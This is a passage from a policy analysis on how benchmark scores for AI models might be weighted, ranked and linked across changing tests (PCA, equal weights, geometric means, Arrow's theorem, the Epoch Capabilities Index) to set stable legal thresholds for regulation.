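|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.25 each) | 0.638 | 0.635 | 0.647 | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.657 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 9 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.598 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 9 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.606 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 10 |
| HumanEval | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.682 | 8 |

Mistral Large passes GPT-4o and joins the class when mathematics gets the extra weight, and Qwen2.5-72B drops out when programming gets it. A much smaller increase for mathematics would also bring Mistral Large into the class. If the other three benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, it overtakes GPT-4o once MATH-level-5 counts for more than about 28% of the total. Mistral's legal duties would therefore depend on a choice between weights such as 25% and 29%, which an official would struggle to justify.

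### What a weight means

Munda and Nardo (2005) show in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a Joint Research Centre paper, that the weights in a weighted average act as exchange rates. Most people read them as statements of importance instead. If the aggregate score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, a model that loses one point on benchmark 1 can make up for it with w₁/w₂ extra points on benchmark 2. With equal weights, the exchange is one for one. In the PCA formula from the proposal, GPQA-diamond has a weight of 3.27 and HumanEval 1.98, so a model needs 1.65 extra points on HumanEval to make up for one point lost on GPQA-diamond.

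The exchange rate between two indicators changes with their units of measurement, even when their importance stays the same. In Munda and Nardo's example, a sustainability index lets €100 million of national income compensate for a fall of one percentage point in protected species. If the index switches to income per person, the same trade might be €100 per person. The weight on income then has to change by a factor of a million relative to the weight on species, although nobody's view of their importance has changed. Converting everything to a common scale doesn't remove the problem, because the exchange rate then depends on the conversion method.

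In AI indexes, a test's influence also depends on how its scores are scaled, not just on its published weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. One of them, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, produces a chess-style rating instead of a percentage. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

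Munda and Nardo accept only one way of setting the weights in a weighted average, which is to ask directly about tradeoffs. Officials would consider two models that differ on only two tests and say how many points on one test make up for a point on the other. Four benchmarks need three such answers, plus the rule that the weights add up to 1. This method is much harder than grading importance, and it assumes exact scores, which a regulator won't have. Still, the question is a good check on any set of weights. For example, an expert might call programming and science equally important but hesitate to say that ten more points on short programming problems make up for ten fewer on graduate-level science.

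### Equal weights

Equal weights are easy to check and don't change when new models join the table. They also give a company little to lobby over once the authority has settled the list of benchmarks. In the proposal's data, PCA produced nearly equal weights, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expect equal weighting to lose very little information. Most composite indicators (indexes that combine several statistics, usually to rank countries) also weight every component equally, according to the standard guide, the OECD and Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008).

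The handbook also warns that equal weighting does not mean "no weights", and that it can hide the lack of any basis for choosing weights. In practice, whoever selects the benchmarks decides how much each subject counts. If the regulator added a second mathematics test to the four benchmarks in the proposal, mathematics would rise from 25% of the score to 40%, without anyone having decided that it matters more.

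An index that includes two indicators of the same thing gives that thing extra weight, which the OECD calls double counting. The usual remedy is to drop one of two closely correlated indicators or reduce the weight of both, but correlation alone can't show whether they measure the same thing. In an index of how ready countries were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Someone still had to judge whether those were two aspects of innovation or one. Likewise, the same models may lead benchmarks in mathematics and programming because developers train for both at once, even if the skills are quite different.

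Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a more fundamental objection. He criticises a proposed measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence and weights each at 10%. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage gets nine points from the pair, as it would with the two scores swapped. Reynolds thinks these failures are very different, because a slow system can still learn over time while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He argues that equal weighting is a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, and that it needs evidence like any other claim.

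Reynolds's illustrative weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, based mainly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. But they give memory storage only 7%, so a system with none would lose fewer points than it does under equal weights. No set of weights in an ordinary average can make an ability a requirement, since enough points elsewhere can always make up for its absence. His practical advice is more useful to a regulator. He recommends publishing the equal-weight score beside the alternative and showing how much the result changes when the assumptions do.

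### Weights set by experts or officials

The OECD says that weights are "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. If so, that is a good reason for accountable people to set them openly. People can also use knowledge that isn't in the scores, for example that a certain skill matters more for cyberattacks than for office work. The proposal's simplified version allows people to choose the weights, possibly through expert consensus.

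One way to collect such judgements is budget allocation, in which each expert distributes a fixed number of points, say 100, and gives more to the benchmarks that matter more. The OECD considers the method suitable for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because the task becomes too demanding with more. It also says that methods of this kind work when there is a well-defined national policy to refer to, and that international comparisons often lack one or produce contradictory answers. A European regulator would probably have the same difficulty, because governments and companies would disagree. Each company could also work out beforehand which weights favoured it. Finally, experts who hand out points are probably thinking about importance, but the formula will use their answers to set how large a gain on one benchmark makes up for a loss on another.

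The Artificial Analysis index shows what weights set by hand look like in practice. These are the weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Category | Test | What it tests | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many source files | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
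| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and not guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | 10% |

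The equally weighted categories limit double counting, because a second coding test would have to share coding's 25%. But choosing the categories took judgment, and the weights inside them still differ by a factor of three. The number of questions in a test also affects how much each answer counts. A model that reliably solves one more of the 40 physics problems gains 0.25 index points, as much as it would gain from 75 more correct answers in AA-Omniscience, where accuracy counts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. A large weight on a small test also adds more of that test's sampling error to the aggregate.

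Artificial Analysis has changed these weights repeatedly. In January 2026 the index had four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. In June the company raised agents to 34%, lowered coding and scientific reasoning to 24% each, and cut general to 18%. In October it returned all four to 25% and renamed the agents category "knowledge work". If the tests had stayed the same, a model that beat a rival by ten points on agent tasks, trailed it by ten on general ones and matched it on the rest would have tied with it overall in January and October but led by 1.6 points in June.

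The company has explained some of the changes. It chose the June weights to emphasise agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that the September version doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers, to 40% of the index, to make it harder for developers to game. The company also dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. So a test's weight can depend on how far the company trusts the results, as well as on the value of the skill being tested.

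All this makes sense for an index that helps customers choose a model, but a regulator couldn't use the weights unchanged. For instance, five percent of the index depends on how rarely a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Constant guessing makes a model less useful to a bank, but not necessarily worse at writing malicious code.

Hand-set weights are easier to defend when they rest on outside evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in real work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. A health ministry choosing software could use weights like these. Frequency is a poor guide for safety law, though, because the misuse that worries regulators most, such as help with a biological weapon, is very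 rare. Safety regulators would need weights based on how much each skill adds to the risk of harm, and nobody has comparable data on that.

### Weights derived from the data

PCA is appealing because no official has to pick the weights. Anyone who runs it on the same table gets the same weights, and a company can't persuade a committee to change them. The resulting score also fits the AI Act's definition fairly well, because it reflects broad ability.

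But the weights measure how scores vary together, not how much each capability matters. The OECD lists this among the weaknesses of PCA, along with its tendency to minimise the contribution of any indicator that doesn't move with the rest. An index might combine three ordinary benchmarks, any two of which have a correlation of 0.6, with a test of some dangerous skill that only a few specialised models have. If the fourth test has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the others, the first principal component gives it 13% of the total weight and each of the others 29%. If the correlation is zero, the fourth test gets no weight, so a model could become far more dangerous in that respect without its aggregate score changing.

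PCA doesn't prevent double counting either. Suppose a table has one test each for science, programming and mathematics, again with correlations of 0.6, so that each gets a third of the weight. If we add a second mathematics test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first and 0.6 with the others, equal weights would raise the total weight of mathematics to 50%. The first component raises it to 53%, because the two mathematics tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the other tests. People still choose the benchmarks, and their choice affects the weights as much as it would without PCA, but the effect is harder to see.

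The weights also depend on which models are in the table. The handbook warns that PCA is sensitive to revised data, small samples and outliers. The failed test runs in the proposal's table are examples of such outliers. Item response theory (IRT), the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, also uses the pattern of scores to infer how much each test should count, so it doesn't show which capabilities ought to matter.

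Another data-based method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country in an index its own weights, chosen to make its score as high as possible. The OECD notes that the method has several estimation problems. In a regulatory table, it would put developers at a disadvantage, despite its name, because a high score brings duties. A model would join the class if any permitted set of weights put it there. That would catch a specialist model that ordinary averages miss, but a company could reasonably object that its rivals were being judged by a different formula.

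### Scoring dangerous skills separately

Defenders of a general score can reply that it was never meant to detect rare dangerous skills, which need their own tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, proposes two triggers. One is general capability, and the other is a set of safety benchmarks for particular harms, namely cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vanschoren argues that a model might do only moderately well on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

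Separate triggers remove the hardest part of the weighting problem, because officials can set a limit for each capability instead of deciding how many points of mathematics are worth a point of skill with pathogens. The weights in the general score are then needed only to measure general capability, and nearly equal weights are probably good enough for that.

The second set of tests isn't ready. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature but says manipulation testing is at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but says many cover only very specific issues and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Some safety benchmarks also measure the wrong thing for this purpose. For example, AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help, not whether it could give that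 help.

To save money, Vanschoren would run the more demanding safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This partly undermines his own argument, because a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the people most likely to misuse it wouldn't care what its developer intended. Running a cheap screening test in each risk area on every model in the table would miss fewer such models.

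### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

A weighted average lets a strong result on one benchmark make up for a weak result on another. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, allows less of this because one very low score pulls the result down. That difference alone can change a classification. With equal weights on the four benchmarks, GPT-4o has a geometric mean of 0.610 and Mistral Large 0.612, the reverse of their order under the plain average. GPT-4o's scores are more uneven, with a higher result than Mistral Large in programming and a lower one in mathematics.

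Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats this as a matter of degree. His formula for the average of n scores s₁ to sₙ has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises gaps even more heavily. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the model's worst score. Fourati calculates M(p) for the whole range from −1 to 1 and uses the average of the results as his measure.

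He applied it to the ten-ability measure that Reynolds criticises, with these results in percent:

| Model | Plain average | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, mainly because it gets zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati argues that the lower score is more accurate, since a system that can't store new memories isn't generally intelligent however well it does in mathematics. He notes in support that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages come from different scales and a harder or easier reasoning test would have given a different match.

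The geometric mean is also sensitive to how zeros are treated. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. GPT-5's published score of 16% corresponds to replacing them with one-millionth of full marks. If they were replaced with 1% of full marks instead, its score would be about 40%. Nobody can measure whether a model's memory is at one-millionth or one-hundredth of the human level, so a law shouldn't depend on the difference.

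Penalising gaps may be right for deciding whether a machine has reached human-like general intelligence, but it could be counterproductive for a safety threshold. For example, a model that scored 95% on a hacking test and 20% on three other tests would have a plain average of 39% and a geometric mean of 30%, while a model that scored 40% on all four would have 40% on both measures. The geometric mean makes the specialist look even less in need of regulation, although low scores on the other tests don't make it a less capable hacker. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model already requires generality, so the aggregate score doesn't have to enforce balance as well.

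The same formula can favour strengths if p is greater than 1. At p = 4, the specialist scores 67% and the even model still scores 40%. But one inflated result, perhaps from contamination, could then put an ordinary model in the class. A plain average for general capability, with separate limits for dangerous skills, seems safer.

### Ranking instead of averaging

Rank-based methods use only the order of the models on each test, not the size of the gaps between them. It therefore makes no difference whether a test reports percentages or chess-style ratings. Using ranks also limits the effect of extreme scores. Munda and Nardo argue that weights can express importance only in a method based on order.

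The method they favour goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician who studied voting. Each benchmark counts as a vote for the better of two models, in proportion to its weight, and the model with the majority wins. GPT-4o beats Mistral Large on three of the four benchmarks, so Mistral Large could pass it only if mathematics had more than half of the total weight, compared with 28% in the averaging method. The drawback is that the method ignores the size of each lead, so GPT-4o's three narrow leads outweigh Mistral Large's much bigger one in mathematics.

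A more common method in AI is the mean win rate, the average share of rival models that a model beats on each test. Suppose models A and B take two tests. A wins the first and B wins the second, so both have a mean win rate of 50%. Then a third company releases model C, which finishes between them on test 1 and last on test 2:

| Model | Test 1 (order: A, C, B) | Test 2 (order: B, A, C) | Mean win rate |
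|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Now A is ahead of B, although neither model has changed or been retested. If A is the reference model, B met the threshold before C came out and misses it afterwards. The release of C, which is worse than A on both tests, has therefore freed B's developer from its legal duties.

When ranks are averaged, adding a model to a table can reverse the order of models already in it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU by accuracy, answering time and length of answer. On world history, Claude 3 Opus came third when ranks were averaged across the 15 most accurate models with complete data. Averaging ranks gives the same order as the mean win rate. When a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 was added, Claude 3 Opus fell to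 fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. The paper reports reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Majority voting avoids that fault, because the comparison between A and B never involves C, but it can produce cycles. In formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that a majority of the three measures put GPT-4 ahead of Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 ahead of GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A regulator that compares each model only with the reference model doesn't need a complete ranking, but it would still get odd results. If GPT-4 were the reference here, GPT-3.5 would join the class and Qwen1.5 would not, although Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5.

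The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer method can escape all these problems. His theorem concerns any rule that turns several rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent overall ranking. If the rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings, it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- When every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
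- No single test always decides the outcome.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank A against B, and not on any other model.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition. Majority voting meets all three, but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. The theorem covers methods that combine rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores. If the weights are fixed, adding a new model can't reverse the order of two existing ones. But it can if the regulator recalculates the means, standard deviations and PCA weights each time a model joins the table, since all of these depend on every model in it.

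Averages are also unstable, since they can change when someone rescales a test in a way that shouldn't matter. *BenchBench* (2024), software from Hardt's research group, Social Foundations of Computation, tests for both kinds of instability. The group examined seven collections of tests that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. It reports a clear trade-off on its project page: the more the tests in a collection disagree about which models are best, the more the collection's overall ranking shifts in response to irrelevant changes.

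This result is awkward for a regulator. If all the tests agree, any weights will do, but the extra tests add little. The proposal calls for diverse benchmarks, and the more diverse they are, the more the classification depends on the weights.

How bad this is depends on the tests. Gordienko and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem assumes every combination of rankings is possible, while real tests follow patterns. Majority voting produces no cycles if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks those on either side lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or 41%. Their measures often conflict because more accurate models are often slower, so a table of only capability tests would probably have fewer conflicts. A regulator could run the same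 check on its own table before relying on majority voting.

### Classifying models without settling the weights

Since no set of weights is clearly correct, the OECD recommends recalculating an index under many plausible choices and publishing the range of results. These choices include different weights, scales and ways of averaging. A regulator could build this into its classification process by deciding which weights are reasonable and checking whether a model's status changes depending on which of them are used.

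The choice of weights rarely changes which models in the proposal's table reach the threshold. If everyone agrees that each of the four benchmarks should have at least 20% of the weight, the four rows with uneven weights in this section's first table are the most extreme cases, because the gap between two weighted averages changes linearly with the weights. Eight of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold in all four cases, and 23 reach it in none. The result depends on the weights only for Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. If the minimum weight falls to 10%, the result depends on the weights for five models, including Llama-2-7b, which has an implausible mathematics score.

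With these data, the regulator could classify 31 of the 33 models without agreeing on the weights, if the scores themselves are accurate. It would still need a rule for the other two, and it should choose that rule before it knows whose models are close to the threshold.

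## How can scores stay comparable when the tests change?

The methods described so far assume that every model took the same tests. This can be true of a table made in a single month, but a regulator has to maintain its table for years. As tests saturate, it must introduce harder ones, on which the older models score close to zero.

### The linking problem

Three mathematics tests illustrate the difficulty. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some at research level. The scores below come from an early data set behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an aggregate score that Epoch AI publishes. A dash means the data set has no score.

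| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | – | 87% | 25% |

Averaging whatever scores are available gives misleading results when models have taken different tests. GPT-4o mini averages 49% and o3-mini 44%, although o3-mini beat it by 70 points on the only test they share. The average is lower for o3-mini because it took a harder test.

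Filling in the gaps would not help much either. Llama 2-7B would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 would get almost everything right on GSM8K. Two models can both score zero, or both score 100%, and still differ in ability. To compare models released years apart, a regulator has to link them through the models and tests in between.

### One scale for models and tests

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adapts the idea to AI with this formula:

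score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 0.5.

With α = 1 for both tests, two models would score as follows:

| | Test 1 (D = 0) | Test 2 (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
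| Model A (C = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Model B (C = 3) | 0.95 | 0.73 |

In practice the maintainer has the scores and must work backwards to the capabilities. Turning the formula around gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose model A took both tests, but model B took only test 2 and an older model, Z, took only test 1. Model A's scores put it one unit above test 1 and one unit below test 2, so test 2 is two units harder. Model B scored 0.73 on test 2, which puts it one unit above that test, at C = 3. Model Z scored 0.27 on test 1, which puts it at C = −1. Models B and Z have no test in common, but model A's results show that they are four units apart. The formula also predicts that model B would have scored 0.95 on test 1.

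This example takes the slopes as given, but a real maintainer has to estimate them too, so each test adds two unknowns and each model adds one. A steep slope means scores climb quickly over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) at the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range.

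### Why nearly saturated tests add little

On a test with D = 0 and α = 1, moving from C = 0 to C = 1 raises the score from 50% to 73%. Moving from C = 3 to C = 4 raises it from 95% to 98%, a difference that a few badly written questions could produce. For small errors, the error in capability is roughly the error in the score divided by α × score × (1 − score). The same error in the score therefore causes an error in capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%.

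*A benchmark is a sensor* applies this reasoning to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% there would put a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, although the paper warns that they vary less near the top. Epoch AI now assumes that the noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale. On that assumption, the uncertainty at 95% is still about 2.3 times what it is at 50%, rather than five times.

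Perfect scores need a special rule because the curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. In November, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the index. A likely reason is that, under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope implies a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% implies 22 points. A model's other results reduce this effect, but a regulator would still have to specify the limit in writing.

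### How well does the method work?

*Rosetta Stone*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (which paid for the work), uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks. It excludes models with three or fewer scores, because they do little to connect the tests, and uses the values of C, D and α that best fit the observed scores.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The team therefore set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande (common-sense questions), at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60, GPT-4o's was 1.77 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45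 to 0.67.

The predictions fit the actual scores well where data were plentiful. They explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25.

As an outside check, the team compared its capability estimates with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The team fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but that comparison covered only about ten models.

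This is decent evidence that linking the tests adds something, but it applies to the 2025 version. Nobody can repeat the check in the same form on the current index, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the tests it combines.

The method has several weaknesses that matter for a legal threshold:

- The newest and hardest tests probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet. A model that does well on such a test may then get too high a capability estimate.
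- The method uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, so IRT doesn't cure double counting.
- Many scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different prompts and tools.

The scale could also help a regulator monitor the pace of progress. When the rate of improvement doubled for all models in simulations, the team detected the change within two or three months. But the method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, so an alarm would justify only a closer look. In the real data, the team found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 from about April 2024.

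### The index in late 2026

The public index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' published scores for the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores so that random guessing earns zero and the highest achievable score becomes one. For example, Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers. If those errors limited the highest achievable score to 57%, GPT-5's 27% at high effort would become 47%. When a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath test, Epoch AI counts only the corrected version.

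To make the numbers readable, Epoch AI pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any other model's index value is then

130 + 20 × (C − C₁₃₀) / (C₁₅₀ − C₁₃₀)

where C₁₃₀ and C₁₅₀ are the raw capabilities of the two pinned models. In the *Rosetta Stone* results those were 1.81 and 2.65, so GPT-4o, at 1.77, gets 130 + 20 × (−0.04 / 0.84), or about 129. The leading models have since moved far beyond the upper pin. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported.

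Epoch AI changed several of the index's rules during 2026. It used to score a model separately at each setting, such as medium or high reasoning effort. By March it was using each model's best result on each test across all settings, as Mordi reported for the website AIgazine. This also changed the pin at 150, which stood for GPT-5 at medium effort at the 2025 launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now stands for GPT-5's best results at any setting. The index included 41 benchmarks in June, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 by December.

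Epoch AI also replaced its statistical method, which looked for the single best value of each unknown. The new Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of values and reports the average for each model with a 90% interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. To be included, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, whereas any four were enough before.

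There are also separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices keep each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using results from that field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index at its release with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

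The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that field Epoch AI adds 34 more and fits all the tests together. Some models have a cybersecurity score but no general one. A regulator could use such an index as a separate trigger for a dangerous skill. A cybersecurity score of 160 means that the model does as well on those tests as expected of a model that scores 160 on the general index. Epoch AI scales all the indices to rise at the same pace as the general one, so a regulator could use them to identify a model that is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not to tell whether hacking ability as a whole is growing faster than other abilities.

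### How a refit can change a model's status

Epoch AI re-estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whenever it adds data. Its *FAQ* says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed".

The earlier example with α = 1 shows how this happens. Model B took only test 2, and its capability of 3 depends on test 2 being two units harder than test 1, an estimate based only on model A's results. Then another company's model takes both tests and scores 0.73 and 0.18, which suggests a gap of 2.5 units. The gap that best fits both models' results is 2.25, so model B rises from 3 to 3.25. If the legal threshold is 3.2, model B's developer now has new duties because of a competitor's results.

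Real scores move by similar amounts. This table compares the scores in Epoch AI's early data set, from around October 2025, with those Epoch AI published in September 2026. For models with several early entries, it uses the highest score.

| Model | Early data set | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
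| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |

A fixed threshold of 145 would have left out o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start and covered both a year later, although the models themselves had not changed. Refitting accounts for only part of this. Some of the models also had results from more tests by then, and the change to best scores across settings probably raised the reasoning models most. At the recent pace of 14 points a year for the leading reasoning models, a shift of 2.8 points equals more than two months of progress.

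Shifts also occur among the newest models and over shorter periods. In June 2026 ProPakistani (2026) reported index values of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. With a threshold of 162, Fable 5 would have joined the class over the summer. This would have mattered legally for Anthropic, even though the change was statistically trivial given the model's 90% interval in September of 159.3 to 165.8.

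This problem is worse for models that score far from the pins. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than the 20 points between the two pinned models. If new data widened the raw gap between the pinned models by 5% and changed nothing else, Fable 5.2's score would drop by about a point. Epoch AI says it may revisit the pins.

### Keeping a legal threshold stable

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose expressing the threshold as the score of a reference model. This cancels out shifts that affect every model's score equally, but it doesn't help when scores change relative to each other. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference, o3 would have been two points below the threshold in the early data and more than a point above it in September 2026.

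A frozen version goes further by fixing the list of tests, and each test's difficulty and slope, on a set date. The authority then calculates a new model's capability from those fixed values and the model's own results, so other models' results can't affect it. This is practical, since Epoch AI already does it for its mathematics and software indices, although it updates the fixed values whenever the general index changes. As with the PCA formula, developers could also calculate their own scores.

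But freezing preserves mistakes. If the authority freezes a hard test soon after its release, when few models can do it, it will probably lock in a difficulty estimate that is too high, and every later model that does well on the test will get too high a score. Waiting until several models have scored in the middle of the test's range would be safer. A frozen list also saturates eventually, and the authority then has to replace it.

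Anchor tests make that replacement easier. They stay the same from one version to the next and every model takes them, so the old and new scales have plenty of results in common. An anchor's questions must range from easy to very hard and stay secret. One anchor is not enough, because any test can become too easy or turn out to be faulty. WinoGrande, which fixed the scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, would be a poor choice today because leading models get nearly all of it right. The first version of FrontierMath would also have been a poor choice, because so many of its problems turned out to be faulty.

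Existing models can also serve as anchors if the authority keeps access to them and tests them on each new benchmark. But they too become less useful as benchmarks get harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath, so new tests harder than those will be almost useless for measuring how far ahead of it today's models are. Each new version should add recent models to the anchors before the old ones score zero on every benchmark.

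Some maintainers may prefer to let the scores move and publish every revision. That keeps the estimates as accurate as the data allow, but somebody still has to decide how a revision affects decisions already made. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has a rule for this. If Epoch AI changes its method or scale, the latest official scores will count, and if the scores change their meaning, the person who settles the bets may adjust them. That discretion is fine for a betting site, but a company facing legal duties would want to know the adjustment beforehand.

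A regulator would probably do best to use both a frozen version of the score for classifying models and a regularly refitted version for monitoring. When the frozen version is no longer useful, the regulator would score all recent models on both it and its replacement, set the new threshold at the reference model's score on the replacement, and publish a list of every model whose status would change. It should decide before seeing that list whether those models keep their old status.

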